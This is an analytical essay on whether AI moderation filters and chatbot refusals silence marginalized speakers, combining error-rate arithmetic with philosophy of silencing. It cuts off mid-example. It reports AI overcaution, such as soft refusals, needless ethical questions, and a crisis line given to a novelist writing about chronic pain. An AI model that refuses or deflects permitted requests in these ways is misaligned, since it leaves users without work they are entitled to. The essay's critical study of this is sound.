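# Do AI Refusals and Content Moderation Silence or Enable Marginalized Speakers?

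## How AI systems filter speech and refuse requests

Content moderation means deciding which speech an online service will carry. On social networks, AI models now score posts, and the platforms remove the ones that seem to break the rules or show them to fewer people. Chatbot services such as ChatGPT also moderate speech. Filters block some of the text that users enter or the model generates, and the chatbot itself refuses some requests.

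These systems make mistakes in ordinary cases. A man may post "I'm gay" and have the post removed because a moderation program marked it as abusive. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro et al., 2025) notes that such programs have often flagged this statement because words for identities appear so often in hostile posts. Similarly, a disabled novelist may ask a chatbot for a scene in which a character talks about years of chronic pain, and get a crisis line number instead. Neither person did anything that a sensible rule would forbid. The question is whether such systems silence people like these or make it safer for them to speak, and under what conditions.

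### From a label to a removed post

A platform's main tool is the classifier, a program that scores a text for a category such as hate or sexual content. To build one, the company writes its rules, workers label sample posts as violations or as acceptable, and engineers train a model on the labels. The model scores each sample, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until the scores are high for posts labeled as violations and low for the rest. The model can then score posts that no worker has seen, often with a separate score for each category, such as 0.9 for violence and 0.05 for sexual content.

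Someone at the company has to choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts, and decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer. A company can combine these actions, for instance by automatically removing posts that score above 0.95 and sending those between 0.7 and 0.95 to human reviewers.

Mistakes begin in training, when the model learns whatever pattern separates the two sets of samples. If most of the samples that contain the word "gay" are insults, the word itself raises the score, and a plain statement of fact ends up scored like an insult. The labels are also unreliable. Proebsting and colleagues cite research in which judgments of toxicity varied between individuals and between groups, so a classifier trained on one pool of workers' labels will tend to reproduce that pool's sense of offense. The Electronic Frontier Foundation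 (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes with approval Rachel Griffin's remark that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible". Disagreement over labels is one reason to take that remark seriously, because a classifier can't be perfectly accurate when people don't agree on the right label.

Outsiders rarely learn where a moderation threshold is set. Platforms have frequently refused to give details of their automated systems or made misleading statements about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. The human reviewers who make the final check may also lose that role, at least at Meta. The company's push to replace moderators with AI worries some employees, according to a Guardian report quoted in WorldbyStorm's *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026).

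### Filters around a chatbot

A chatbot's developer can use the same sort of classifier as a moderation filter. The filter scores the user's prompt before the model gets it, the model's answer before the user sees it, or both. If a score exceeds the threshold, the user gets a stock notice instead of an answer.

Many developers send the text to another company's moderation service instead of building this filter themselves. Proebsting and colleagues audited five of these services, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google Cloud's. Some services return a yes-or-no flag, so the provider has already picked the threshold. Others return a score and the developer picks the threshold, so the same short story can pass in one app and fail in another that uses the same classifier.

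A platform may send a doubtful post to a human reviewer, but a chatbot's filter is usually the last step and removes text without human review. Someone whose post is removed has at least written it and may have a copy, whereas a filter on a chatbot's output can keep a text from ever reaching the person who asked for it. Proebsting and colleagues worry most about fiction and scripts, because stories include violence, sex and cruelty without endorsing them. They cite a 2024 audit by Mahomed and colleagues in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged many television episode summaries, including some from shows rated PG.

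### Refusals trained into the assistant

The assistant can also refuse a request without a filter. After a language model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further on sample prompts with preferred answers, which makes such answers more likely. People write or rank the answers, or another model does so using written rules. When a prompt breaks the rules, the preferred answer is some form of refusal. The boundary between answering and refusing is spread through the model's weights, so nobody can read it as a number, unlike the classifier's threshold, and it may shift when a user rewords the request.

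A refusal is an assistant's failure to do what the user asked. In a hard refusal, the assistant declines openly. In a soft refusal, it evades the task or asks needless questions, as in the case of the novelist and the crisis line. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a polite example, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI considers it correct to write the plan, and a violation to respond with a list of ethical questions to consider first, which leaves the user without a plan even though the assistant never says no.

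OpenAI has been moving away from hard refusals for some time. Its August 2025 paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a new training method for GPT-5. In the paper's example, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The prompt doesn't show whether the user is planning a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives. The new method trains the model to make its answer as helpful as possible while keeping it safe. OpenAI reported gains in both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training. The change makes refusals harder to study, because partial answers are harder to count than "I can't help with that" and a search for stock refusal phrases will miss them.

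### What an error rate does to a group

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags acceptable text and a false negative when it passes text that breaks the rules. Because most speech is acceptable, even a low false positive rate leads to many wrongful removals.

If 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000 will remove 900 bad posts and 1,980 acceptable ones. About 69% of its removals will be mistakes, yet the company could truthfully advertise that the filter handles 97.9% of all posts correctly.

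Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The rows on either side use invented figures for the same filter at a stricter and a looser setting.

| Threshold | Bad posts removed | Bad posts left up | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags more) | 970 | 30 | 4,950 | 84% |
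| Middle | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 69% |
| High (flags less) | 700 | 300 | 495 | 41% |

Moving from the middle setting to the high one keeps 1,485 more acceptable posts visible, along with 200 more bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the posts are and whom they hurt, which these counts don't measure.

If one group writes a tenth of the acceptable posts (9,900), and the filter at the middle setting wrongly removes 4% of them instead of 2%, the group loses 396 acceptable posts instead of 198. Across the whole platform, the share of removals that are mistakes rises only from 69% to 71%, and overall accuracy falls only from 97.9% to 97.7%, so a company that watches only the totals could easily miss the difference. But a member of the group who writes 50 acceptable posts a month can expect to lose two of them, while anyone else who writes as many can expect to lose one. The losses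 will probably be uneven within the group too. If words about identity raise a post's score, the people who write most about their own lives will lose the most posts.

Proebsting and colleagues have a measure for this gap, which they call speech suppression. They take the false positive rate for acceptable text related to one group and divide it by the rate for all acceptable text in the dataset:

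speech suppression for group *i* = P(flagged | acceptable, group *i*) ÷ P(flagged | acceptable)

A value of 1 means the classifier wrongly flags the group's text at the overall rate, and a higher value means it over-flags that text. In the example, the value is 4% divided by 2.2%, or about 1.8. It is below 2 because the overall rate includes the group's own posts. The sample excludes rule-breaking text because some groups attract more hate speech than others, and including that abuse would raise the average score of everything written about those groups.

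Counting only false positives keeps the measure clean but makes it one-sided, as Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge. A filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. False negatives can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 bad posts attack the same group. At the ordinary miss rate of 10%, 30 of them stay up. If the classifier misses 20% of these posts, perhaps because they use coded language, 60 stay up. The same people can have more of their own posts removed and also see more of the posts that attack them.

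### Who counts as a marginalized speaker

Here, a marginalized speaker is someone whose group has less social power or credibility in a given setting, for example because of race, religion, sexuality, disability, language or political repression. The same group can be marginalized in one setting and not in another, as with Christians, who are the religious majority in the United States but a persecuted minority in some other countries. A dissident may belong to the dominant ethnic group and still be unable to publish safely.

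People also contest the label for other reasons. It combines groups with little in common, and it can suggest that their members agree about what moderation should do, when many do not. Moderation errors also do not consistently match differences in social power. Across nine identity groups, Proebsting and colleagues found over-flagging for every group except straight people and Christians, so text about men and white people was over-flagged too. Over-flagging alone therefore does not prove that a system works against less powerful groups. Audits like this one also sort texts by the group they relate to, which is often a poor guide to who wrote them, because a hostile outsider and a member of the group can use the same words.

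### What developers now write about refusal

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which it updated on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said it had reorganized the rules around five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

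That March, OpenAI had illustrated the difference between defaults and hard rules. A user can set aside the default against abusive language by asking for a roast, but no instruction from a user or developer can override the rule against helping with a bomb.

The ranking of instructions matters as much as the list of limits. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated October 27, 2025, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds an app on the model, then the user's. Developers may restrict their apps heavily, which OpenAI defended because it expected overly restrictive apps to be less competitive. Competition gives little protection to a small group whose departure would barely hurt a developer's business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with the old one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

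Some of the new text favors helping. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. If that is right, it matters particularly for marginalized speakers, whose acceptable requests, such as a story with a slur in it or a question about self-harm from someone who studies it, often look like forbidden ones. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

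AI systems do not always follow their written rules. In an earlier post, OpenAI said the Spec was meant to cover all the reasons its models should refuse, so any other refusal is a defect by its own standard. OpenAI concedes that such defects exist. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally produce unintended behavior, and a model can apply what it learned to situations where it does not fit. The Spec also governs only the model. Monitoring and policy enforcement are separate parts of the product, and a filter can block what the Spec allows.

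A user whose request is blocked may have no clear way to appeal. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and found them comprehensive, but usually lacking detail about how moderation works in practice and how users can appeal. The study also examined Reddit discussions of these tools and found that moderation widely succeeded in blocking malicious material, but that users were often frustrated by its failures and by the support they received afterwards.

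### The two claims

Critics claim that these systems silence marginalized speakers. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) quotes a warning that biased datasets and opaque training can amplify existing inequalities. In the second part of the series, EFF argues that moderation mistakes disproportionately affect journalists, activists, artists and marginalized communities. But EFF does not want moderation to stop, and it describes both under-enforcement and over-enforcement as persistent problems. It says better-trained models could reduce wrongful removals, but considers it undecided whether they will.

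The opposing claim is that moderation protects these speakers' ability to speak, because people who face constant abuse leave or stop posting. Proebsting and colleagues, who audited only wrongful blocking, accept that their focus is in some tension with the worry that abuse drives people away. The same filter could delete a person's post and a threat against that person. The strength of the critics' claim depends first on what "silence" means, and philosophers have used the word for several different wrongs.

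## What philosophers mean by silencing

In the everyday sense, a government silences an editor by jailing her, and a platform silences a user by deleting a post. Philosophers have focused more on a less obvious case, in which someone speaks and the hearer knows what each word means, but the speaker still can't do what other people do with the same words. They start from the work of J.L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher whose *How to Do Things with Words* came out in 1962.

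### Saying, doing and causing

Suppose Marta, an immigrant laborer on a building site, notices a slipped clamp on the scaffold and tells the foreman, "That clamp is loose." Austin would distinguish three acts in this remark. Her locutionary act is saying words that mean a particular clamp is loose. Her illocutionary act is what she does in saying them, which is to warn the foreman. Her perlocutionary act is what she brings about by saying them, such as alarming him or getting him to clear the scaffold.

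The words alone don't determine the illocutionary act, since Marta could use the same sentence to complain about whoever fitted the clamp or to excuse herself from climbing. One act can also succeed when another fails. If the foreman understands that Marta is warning him but shrugs it off, she has still warned him, even though she hasn't persuaded him.

Illocutionary acts have conditions, and Austin thought they could go wrong in different ways. Caponetto (2020), in *A Comprehensive Definition of Illocutionary Silencing*, illustrates one of these with a drunken wedding guest who interrupts the service to pronounce the couple husband and wife. The guest lacks the authority, so the act misfires and does not marry the couple. By contrast, someone who makes an insincere promise has still promised. Austin also thought that an act such as warning needs uptake, the hearer's recognition of the act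 the speaker means to perform. Much of the dispute about silencing is over whether such acts do need uptake.

### Words without the act

In 1993 Rae Langton used Austin's framework to defend the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that the free speech of men silences the free speech of women. MacKinnon was writing about pornography, and Langton argued that it can silence women even if it doesn't stop them from talking. Speech matters because people do things with it, and those acts succeed only under certain conditions, some of which other people control. Someone who removes one of these conditions can prevent the act without preventing the speaker from saying the words. Langton called this illocutionary disablement.

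Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, restates the argument using a distinction from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Directive rules forbid things and attach penalties, as the law against theft does. Empowering rules create abilities, such as the ability to make a will. Breaking a directive rule is an offense, but failing to meet an empowering rule means that the act doesn't take place. A will without the required formalities, for example, is what Hart called a "nullity". Someone can therefore be silenced either by banning their words or by making those words void.

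Langton's examples are political. Under apartheid, a Black South African who tried to vote did not cast a vote. Before the law changed, a man in Britain who said "I do" to another man did not marry him. Until 1991, a wife in Britain who said "No" to her husband did not legally refuse him, because the law treated marriage as consent that she couldn't retract. Nobody needed to forbid these people to speak, but Langton adds that the outcome can look much like a ban, because people who know their words won't count may not bother to say them.

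These examples are convincing partly because a legal rule supports each one, whereas no statute determines who can warn a foreman. Langton thinks social norms play the same role in ordinary speech, but concedes that the argument still lacks an account of them. McGowan (2009), in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal*, had already noticed a related gap. In several of Langton's original examples, including voting and gay marriage, the act fails because no convention supports it, not because the hearer misunderstands. A poll worker in apartheid South Africa could understand perfectly well what a Black voter was trying to do. For everyday warnings and refusals, the argument needs a different basis.

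### A hearer ready to recognize the act

Hornsby and Langton (1998) hold in *Free Speech and Illocution* that a speaker fully succeeds in an act like warning or refusing only if the hearer recognizes what she is trying to do. Imagine that Marta's foreman believes immigrant crews are always looking for a reason to stop work. When she tells him that the clamp is loose, he takes it as an excuse. Although she has spoken clearly, truthfully and in his language, she has not fully succeeded in warning him.

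The central case in this literature is sexual refusal. A woman says "No", meaning to refuse, but the man thinks women say this when they are willing, so he doesn't recognize it as a refusal. Hornsby and Langton argue that pornography helps produce such hearers by depicting women who say "No" without meaning to refuse. If so, as McGowan explains, pornographers' right to free speech conflicts with women's, and an appeal to free speech can't settle the conflict by itself.

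The same thing can happen to a book. Linda Marchiano, who starred in a famous pornographic film, wrote *Ordeal* to describe the beatings, rape and threats behind her performance. Nobody cut any of the text, but sellers advertised the book in catalogs of sexual material. Caponetto reads this as a failure of uptake, in which some people mistook a protest against pornography for more pornography.

Whether pornography trains people to mishear refusals is an empirical question. Langton cites a 2013 study by Coy and colleagues, who gave teenagers in England fictional scenarios in which consent was absent. The teenagers tended to see consent anyway, for instance in a girl's clothes, even when she had said no. Some also described learning from pornography how people have sex. The study is decent evidence that hearers can treat a spoken "No" as irrelevant, but weaker evidence that pornography is the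 cause, since the teenagers could have picked up the attitude from friends or family.

### Does a refusal need a listener?

Alexander Bird argued in 2002 that refusing does not require uptake. In *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal*, Mikkola (2011) thinks the Hornsby-Langton view is indefensible if Bird is right, but defends the view against his objection.

Bird relied mostly on examples, and *Saying and Doing* (Grünberg 2011) quotes and answers two of them. In one, a burglar sees a sign about fierce guard dogs, takes it for a bluff, and gets bitten. He cannot reasonably complain that nobody warned him. In the other, Dorothy writes a will leaving £1,000,000 to a cats' home, and nobody finds it until some time after her death. Bird holds that she left the money to the cats' home when she wrote the will, before anyone else had read it.

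The intuition also applies at the building site. If the scaffold collapsed, Marta could say to the foreman, "I warned you," and most people would agree with her, whatever he had thought at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a respectable theory that supports this intuition, on which a person performs a speech act by openly taking on the commitment that goes with it. On that view, Marta has warned the foreman once she openly commits herself to the claim that the clamp is dangerous, and his prejudice can't undo that.

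But Bird's examples are less damaging than they look. The burglar arguably recognized the sign as a warning and was wrong only about whether it was sincere, in which case uptake took place. Wills are a poor guide to ordinary speech because the law decides when one is valid. Grünberg also objects that if Dorothy's son found the will and thought it was left over from his children's game of playing lawyers, Dorothy would have told nobody what she wanted. Grünberg defines a fully successful illocutionary act as the speaker's action together with the hearer's understanding. This definition is coherent, but Bird could decline to adopt it.

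Daniel Jacobson had already criticized Langton's account in 1995. He proposed a weaker condition, on which an utterance is a warning if a competent hearer would take it as one. Under this condition, one bigoted foreman can't stop Marta from warning him, which is an attractive result. Hornsby and Langton reply that "competent hearer" most naturally means someone who would recognize the act the speaker intends, so the proposal amounts to the view that a speaker need only aim at uptake.

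Jacobson's other complaint is more troubling. If the woman in Langton's example never refused, the man had no refusal to ignore. This seems to imply what Jacobson called an "absurd result", that she consented and he did not rape her. Hornsby and Langton reply that this doesn't follow, because a woman must intend to consent in order to do so, and a man's belief that she has consented is never enough to make it so. His belief may matter in court, since many legal definitions of rape depend on whether he was reckless, but it doesn't change what she did. Similarly, the foreman's mistake may prevent Marta's warning from succeeding, but it can't turn what she said into an excuse.

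This answer works only because Hornsby and Langton treat uptake as necessary for the act but not sufficient. Some theorists go further and hold that the addressee's uptake largely determines which act the speaker performs. *Whose Uptake Matters?* (Harrison and Tanter 2024) points out that such theories still appear to have a troubling result for refusal and consent.

### Getting the refusal across

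Part of the dispute is over how to use verbs like "warn" and "refuse." Hornsby and Langton accept that these verbs may apply in a loose sense even when the hearer misses the point, but say they mean acts that fully succeed. McGowan makes this concession more useful by separating the act from its communication. When a police officer signals a motorist to pull over, the motorist arguably has to do so even if he doesn't understand the signal. The officer has given an order but hasn't communicated it. So even if Bird and Jacobson are right that a woman can refuse without uptake, she would still have failed to communicate her refusal to the man.

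Ishani Maitra's version drops Austin's disputed category and builds on Paul Grice, who analyzed meaning through the intentions that speakers want their hearers to recognize. Spewak, in *Perlocutionary Silencing*, summarizes her account as treating silencing as systematic interference with communication. A person who speaks literally to an attentive audience that understands her words can reasonably expect to communicate what she means, and silencing defeats that expectation. Maitra and McGowan seem to me to have preserved the part of the theory that matters for free speech, because Marta's loss is the same whether we call it a failed warning or a warning that never got through. Klieber, in *Silencing Conversational Silences*, extends Maitra's account to silences that communicate something, as when Marta's crew stop work in wordless protest and the foreman sees only laziness.

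Maitra and McGowan disagree about what refusal requires. Maitra thinks a woman refuses successfully as soon as her audience recognizes her intention to refuse. McGowan thinks refusing also takes authority. Sally may convince Carl that Cindy doesn't want to have sex with him, but that doesn't let Sally refuse on Cindy's behalf, because only Cindy has authority over access to her body.

McGowan derives another kind of silencing from this. The hearer recognizes the refusal but wrongly thinks the speaker has no right to make it. A slave owner may think this about a woman he regards as his property, and an employer may think it about a worker who turns down overtime. In 2009 McGowan doubted that this violates free speech, because the communication has succeeded, but still considered it seriously harmful. If a man understands the refusal, accepts that the woman has the right to refuse, and rapes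 her anyway, he silences her in neither sense, so on this account people can ignore a speaker completely without silencing her.

### When a misunderstanding counts as silencing

People misunderstand one another all day, and a foreman who can't hear Marta over a drill has not silenced her. Caponetto offers a definition that is meant to leave such cases out. A hearer silences a speaker's act when four things hold:

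- The hearer fails to recognize that some condition for the act's success holds.
- The speaker's attempt does in fact meet that condition.
- The normal conditions for communication hold, including audibility and a shared language.
- The failure is systematic.

The definition is wider than Hornsby and Langton's because uptake is only one of the things a hearer can miss. The foreman could fail to see that Marta intends a warning. He could see that but think she is lying to get a break. He could think she is joking. Or he could believe she is sincere but assume that a laborer isn't competent to judge a scaffold. In Caponetto's example of unrecognized seriousness, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, an actor on stage sees a real fire and tries to warn the audience, but they stay in their seats because they think the shouting is part of the play.

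Several philosophers doubt that mistaken suspicion of lying belongs on the list, because an insincere warning is still a warning. A foreman who thinks Marta is lying has received her warning and merely declined to act on it. Caponetto responds that illocutionary acts invite a response by convention, as an order invites obedience, and that a hearer who thinks a refusal is a pretense won't experience it as an invitation to stop. I find this only partly convincing. It shows that wrongful disbelief damages the exchange, but it also makes illocutionary silencing overlap heavily with ordinary disbelief, and the two may need different remedies.

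The last condition, that the failure be systematic, matters most. Other writers usually call a failure systematic when widespread beliefs cause it. In 2016, McGowan and three co-authors identified a problem with that definition. In their example, Sally is drowning and doesn't want to be saved. She says "No" to Peter, a passer-by, who takes it as a cry of despair because he believes, like nearly everyone, that drowning people want help. A widespread belief caused the mistake, but it seems wrong to say that Sally was silenced.

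Caponetto instead asks whether rephrasing would help. Sally could say "No! Let me drown" and Peter would understand. The woman whose hearer believes that all women secretly want sex can't fix the problem with better wording. Neither can Marta, if "Get everyone down" and "Someone will fall" both sound to the foreman like more excuses. She might drag him over to the clamp, but that would be a way around the failed warning. Jacobson suggests that women can refuse by physically resisting, but Caponetto similarly replies that resistance may stop a man without being an act of refusal.

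The test also counts people as silenced when nobody oppresses their group. Caponetto imagines a man named Arnold who believes that people with blue eyes invent stories to boast, so he doesn't believe blue-eyed Oliver, who really has bought a yacht. No wording will help Oliver, so he meets the definition. Caponetto accepts this result and treats silencing as separate from social injustice, while agreeing that members of less powerful groups are more exposed to silencing. Someone who wants to show that a practice silences marginalized speakers must therefore show both that hearers systematically fail to recognize their acts and that this failure is linked to the group's social position.

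### Disbelief and self-censorship

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about her identity. Jurors may doubt a witness because he is Black, and police officers may doubt a woman who reports a rape because they think women often lie about it. On the building site, the foreman knows that Marta is warning him but discounts the warning because she is an immigrant. Fricker also offers lost credibility as a rival explanation of the refusal case. The difference between the explanations matters in practice because a man who can't tell that a woman is refusing needs to learn something different from a man who won't take her word for anything.

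Kristie Dotson described two further practices in 2011. In testimonial quieting, the audience doesn't recognize the speaker as someone who knows things. The foreman might not treat Marta's remark as information at all, and ask the apprentice beside her whether the scaffold is safe. In testimonial smothering, the speaker holds back some or all of her testimony because it's unsafe to give it to that audience. If Marta expects the foreman to mock her or send her home, she may say only that the scaffold looks a bit odd, or say nothing.

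Smothering is the hardest of these to observe. *Who whom?* (de Gaynesford, 2023) links Dotson's work to cases in which people silence themselves because of other people's faults, and contrasts these with cases in which the faults are their own. In one example, a foreign aid worker talks at length at home about the poor community where she has lived, but gives the community itself a much shorter talk because facing its members makes her realize how much she doesn't understand. An observer might see a nervous speaker and a shortened talk in both kinds of case. Self-silencing also leaves very few traces, as de Gaynesford notes. A quiet group may be afraid, tactful or uninterested, and counting what its members say won't show which.

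### Understood and still shut out

The speakers described so far have lost their words, the recognition of their speech acts, or their credibility. Spewak thinks a speaker can keep all three and still be silenced. In perlocutionary silencing, other people illegitimately deprive a participant of influence on the conversation.

One of Spewak's examples is a literature class on *Frankenstein*. A student suggests discussing Frankenstein's motivation, and the teacher says the class will return to it. He doesn't intend to, because he thinks a female student couldn't discuss it well. He has understood her suggestion, so her illocutionary act has succeeded. But students in a class are entitled to some say in what it discusses, and he denies her that say because of a prejudice.

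The other main example is a questioner who never lets a speaker finish her argument. The speaker proposes a basic income and says it would reduce depression, among other things. Her opponent asks whether depression is a real issue, then whether drug companies invented the problem, then asks for citations. Each question obliges her to answer, and she never gets back to the basic income. Marta's foreman could do the same by asking where she trained, who taught her about clamps and which regulation she has in mind, until the shift is over. Spewak uses the account to explain how "All Lives Matter" silences Black Lives Matter, and how "Not All Men" silences women who describe sexual harassment.

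Spewak does not count ordinary disappointment as silencing. A host whose guests can't come to dinner has not been silenced, and neither has a debater who meets a good counterexample. Whether a case counts as silencing therefore depends on the word "illegitimately". Spewak stipulates that the teacher in the classroom example is prejudiced, but in a real classroom somebody would have to show this, because teachers postpone many questions for lack of time.

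*On Silencing* (McGowan 2026) describes three ways for communication to fail: others may prevent a person from speaking, they may misunderstand her, or they may understand her and still not respond as they should, for instance by disbelieving an assertion or disregarding a refusal. One of the book's chapter titles uses the term "impact prevention" for this last failure. It appears to include the case of a man who understands a refusal and overrides it, which McGowan's 2009 account had left out. This broader usage covers a complaint that speakers do make, but it also makes the charge of silencing harder to prove, because one has to say how much effect the speaker was entitled to.

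### What would count as evidence

Each kind of silencing produces different evidence, so a count of deleted posts, for example, measures only the loss of words. The table lists the evidence needed to identify each kind, whether the suspected cause is a foreman or a filter, which the next section discusses.

| Kind of silencing | What the speaker loses | Who blocks it | What would count as evidence |
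|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the words | The utterance, or its delivery | Whoever bans, deletes or threatens | Records of removals, penalties or threats |
| Langton's disablement by rule | The power to perform the act | Those who make or uphold the rule | A law or practice under which the same words count for one group and not for another |
| Failed uptake, as Hornsby and Langton describe it | Recognition of the act | Hearers, and possibly those who shaped their expectations | Hearers who know the language name the wrong act, even after the speaker rephrases |
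| The further recognition failures in Caponetto | Recognition that she is sincere, serious or has the authority | Hearers | Hearers name the right act but wrongly call it a lie, a joke or out of place, whatever wording she tries |
| Fricker's testimonial injustice | Credibility | Prejudiced hearers | Belief in the same statement falls when only the speaker's apparent identity changes |
| Dotson's quieting | Standing as someone who knows | The audience | People looking for information pass over qualified members of one group |
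| Dotson's smothering | The part of her testimony that she holds back | The speaker herself, because of the audience | Interviews or drafts show what she left out and why, and other speakers' experience shows that the risk was real |
| Spewak's perlocutionary silencing | Fair influence on the conversation | Other participants | Transcripts show that people understood her point and diverted it, and comparable points from others got a hearing |

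## Whether a filter or a refusal can silence a speaker

Suppose that Marta, the laborer who warned her foreman about the scaffold, instead posts on a social network that the clamp is loose, and a classifier deletes her post before anyone reads it. The platform has silenced her in the everyday sense, which doesn't depend on a theory of speech acts.

But Marta's readers never received her warning, so they didn't misunderstand it, and this isn't a failure of uptake. Caponetto's definition of illocutionary silencing doesn't cover the case either, because deleting a message removes the normal conditions for communication, as a loud drill does. Unlike the drill noise, though, the deletion results from a threshold that somebody chose.

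Wrongful deletion counts as silencing only when it is systematic. Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, describes legal incentives that could make it so. European Union rules on copyright and terrorist content push platforms to screen material in advance, while most social media laws impose no penalty for removing lawful speech. The EU's Digital Services Act tells platforms to have regard for fundamental rights, but Golunova thinks they still run little legal risk when they remove too much. A company that expects legal trouble only for what it leaves up has a reason to set a low threshold for removal.

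That incentive affects everyone who posts, so it isn't evidence that a platform silences immigrants in particular. Establishing that would require removal records showing that immigrants lose acceptable posts more often than other people who write about similar things. It would also matter whether immigrants could get the same message out by rewording it or posting it elsewhere.

### A post that stays up but out of sight

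The platform could instead leave Marta's post on her page and keep it out of other people's feeds. Gillespie (2022) documents in *Do Not Recommend* that platforms use classifiers to demote posts they consider too misleading, risky or offensive to recommend but not bad enough to remove. In *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Étienne Brown says a platform engages in hidden moderation when it limits a post's spread because it considers the post undesirable or close to breaking a rule, and doesn't tell the author. His definition excludes a post that does badly because an algorithm predicts that few people will like it, since nobody has penalized it.

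One of Brown's examples is a comment that only its author can see. Hiding a comment this way keeps it from readers as completely as deleting it, and in one respect it is worse. Marta could respond to a removal notice by rewording the comment, appealing, or phoning a safety inspector, but if her comment is hidden, she just waits for replies that can't come.

Milder demotion reduces a speaker's reach but leaves her some readers who understand her. The nearest philosophical category is Spewak's perlocutionary silencing, in which others illegitimately deprive a speaker of influence. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people on social media mostly speak to communicate, so making a post very hard to find can frustrate the same interests as removing it. Demotion therefore needs a justification, as removal does. But Brown doesn't think platforms owe every user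 a large audience, because guaranteeing one would restrict other people's freedom to ignore posts that bore them. Brown also cites an estimate that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of views, so a small readership is poor evidence that a speaker has been demoted.

Brown's objection to hidden moderation doesn't depend on showing that it wrongs the person whose post disappears from view. The blog essay first considers an argument of that kind, based on Kate Vredenburgh's claim that people subject to power have a right to an explanation, so that they can follow the rules and contest mistakes. Some philosophers doubt that this right exists, and Vredenburgh limits it to institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Brown suspects that large platforms qualify, but offers a democratic argument that works even if they don't:

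- Citizens have a duty to help make their institutions just, and a just democracy gives everyone a fair chance to influence politics.
- Citizens can't correct an unfair distribution of that chance if they can't detect it.
- Platforms that conceal their penalties, and benefit from doing so, obstruct citizens in carrying out this duty. They thereby wrong the public, including people who have never opened an account.

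This is a good argument for disclosure, but it isn't evidence of silencing, because it starts from the fact that outsiders can't tell whether LGBTQ users, Black Lives Matter supporters, pro-Palestinian activists or conservatives lose more reach than others, although members of all these groups have complained. The argument would also allow a platform to publish figures for whole groups without ever telling Marta about her post. Brown accepts that such figures might suffice in principle, but doubts that companies will produce them, and so prefers to let users see the history of penalties on any post or account. There would be exceptions, such as a 40-year-old who repeatedly tries to befriend 14-year-olds, whom a platform shouldn't alert that it has restricted him.

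Demotion might also discourage people from writing at all. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) mathematically models how people decide whether to post based on the reach they expect. In the model, moderation that is neutral between two ideological groups can still lead the minority to post less. Under other conditions, stricter moderation leads both groups to post more acceptable content, because removing toxic posts leaves more reach for the rest. The first result resembles Dotson's smothering, except that the speaker expects a small audience instead of a hostile one.

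The model shows that this could happen, but data are needed to establish whether it does. A sudden drop in a creator's views isn't enough evidence, because an ordinary prediction about engagement can cause the same drop. Researchers would need the platform's own record of penalties, and would have to find that penalties took more readers from one group's posts than from similar posts by others.

### A report of racism that a filter labels as hate

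Suppose the foreman calls Marta a slur. She posts his exact words and says that he said them to her. A classifier gives the post a high score for hate, so the platform removes it and records a violation against her account, treating her as the attacker even though she was reporting an attack.

Of the cases considered here, this one comes closest to a failure of uptake, because the system treats Marta's post as a different act from the one she performed. The match is imperfect because uptake requires a hearer, and a classifier only computes a score. Marta's friends would have understood her at once, but they never saw the post.

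The match is closer once people act on the label. A human reviewer who confirms the label misrecognizes her report, as does a colleague who hears that she lost her account for hate speech and believes it. Regardless of what anyone believes, she can also lose her account after enough violations. In that respect her situation resembles Langton's disablement by rule, in which the same words count as a different act, or as no act, depending on who has the power to decide.

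Researchers can check this with Caponetto's test of rewording. If Marta replaces the slur with asterisks and the post goes through, she has lost an exact quotation, which may matter as evidence, but she can still report the abuse. If every version gets the same label, while her coworker's report of a stolen bicycle stays up, the failure looks systematic. Researchers could call it failed uptake in Hornsby and Langton's sense only if they also found that human reviewers mistook her report for some other act, because an error by the classifier alone is a wrongful deletion.

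### Judging the act or its effects

In a similar case in July 2022, a Facebook user in Iran posted a cartoon in which the beard of the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, formed a fist gripping a chained woman. The caption included "death to" the "anti-women Islamic government" and its leader. Meta removed the post under its rule against violence and incitement. Fisher and Howard (2024), in *Ambiguous Threats*, use the case to ask what such rules should target.

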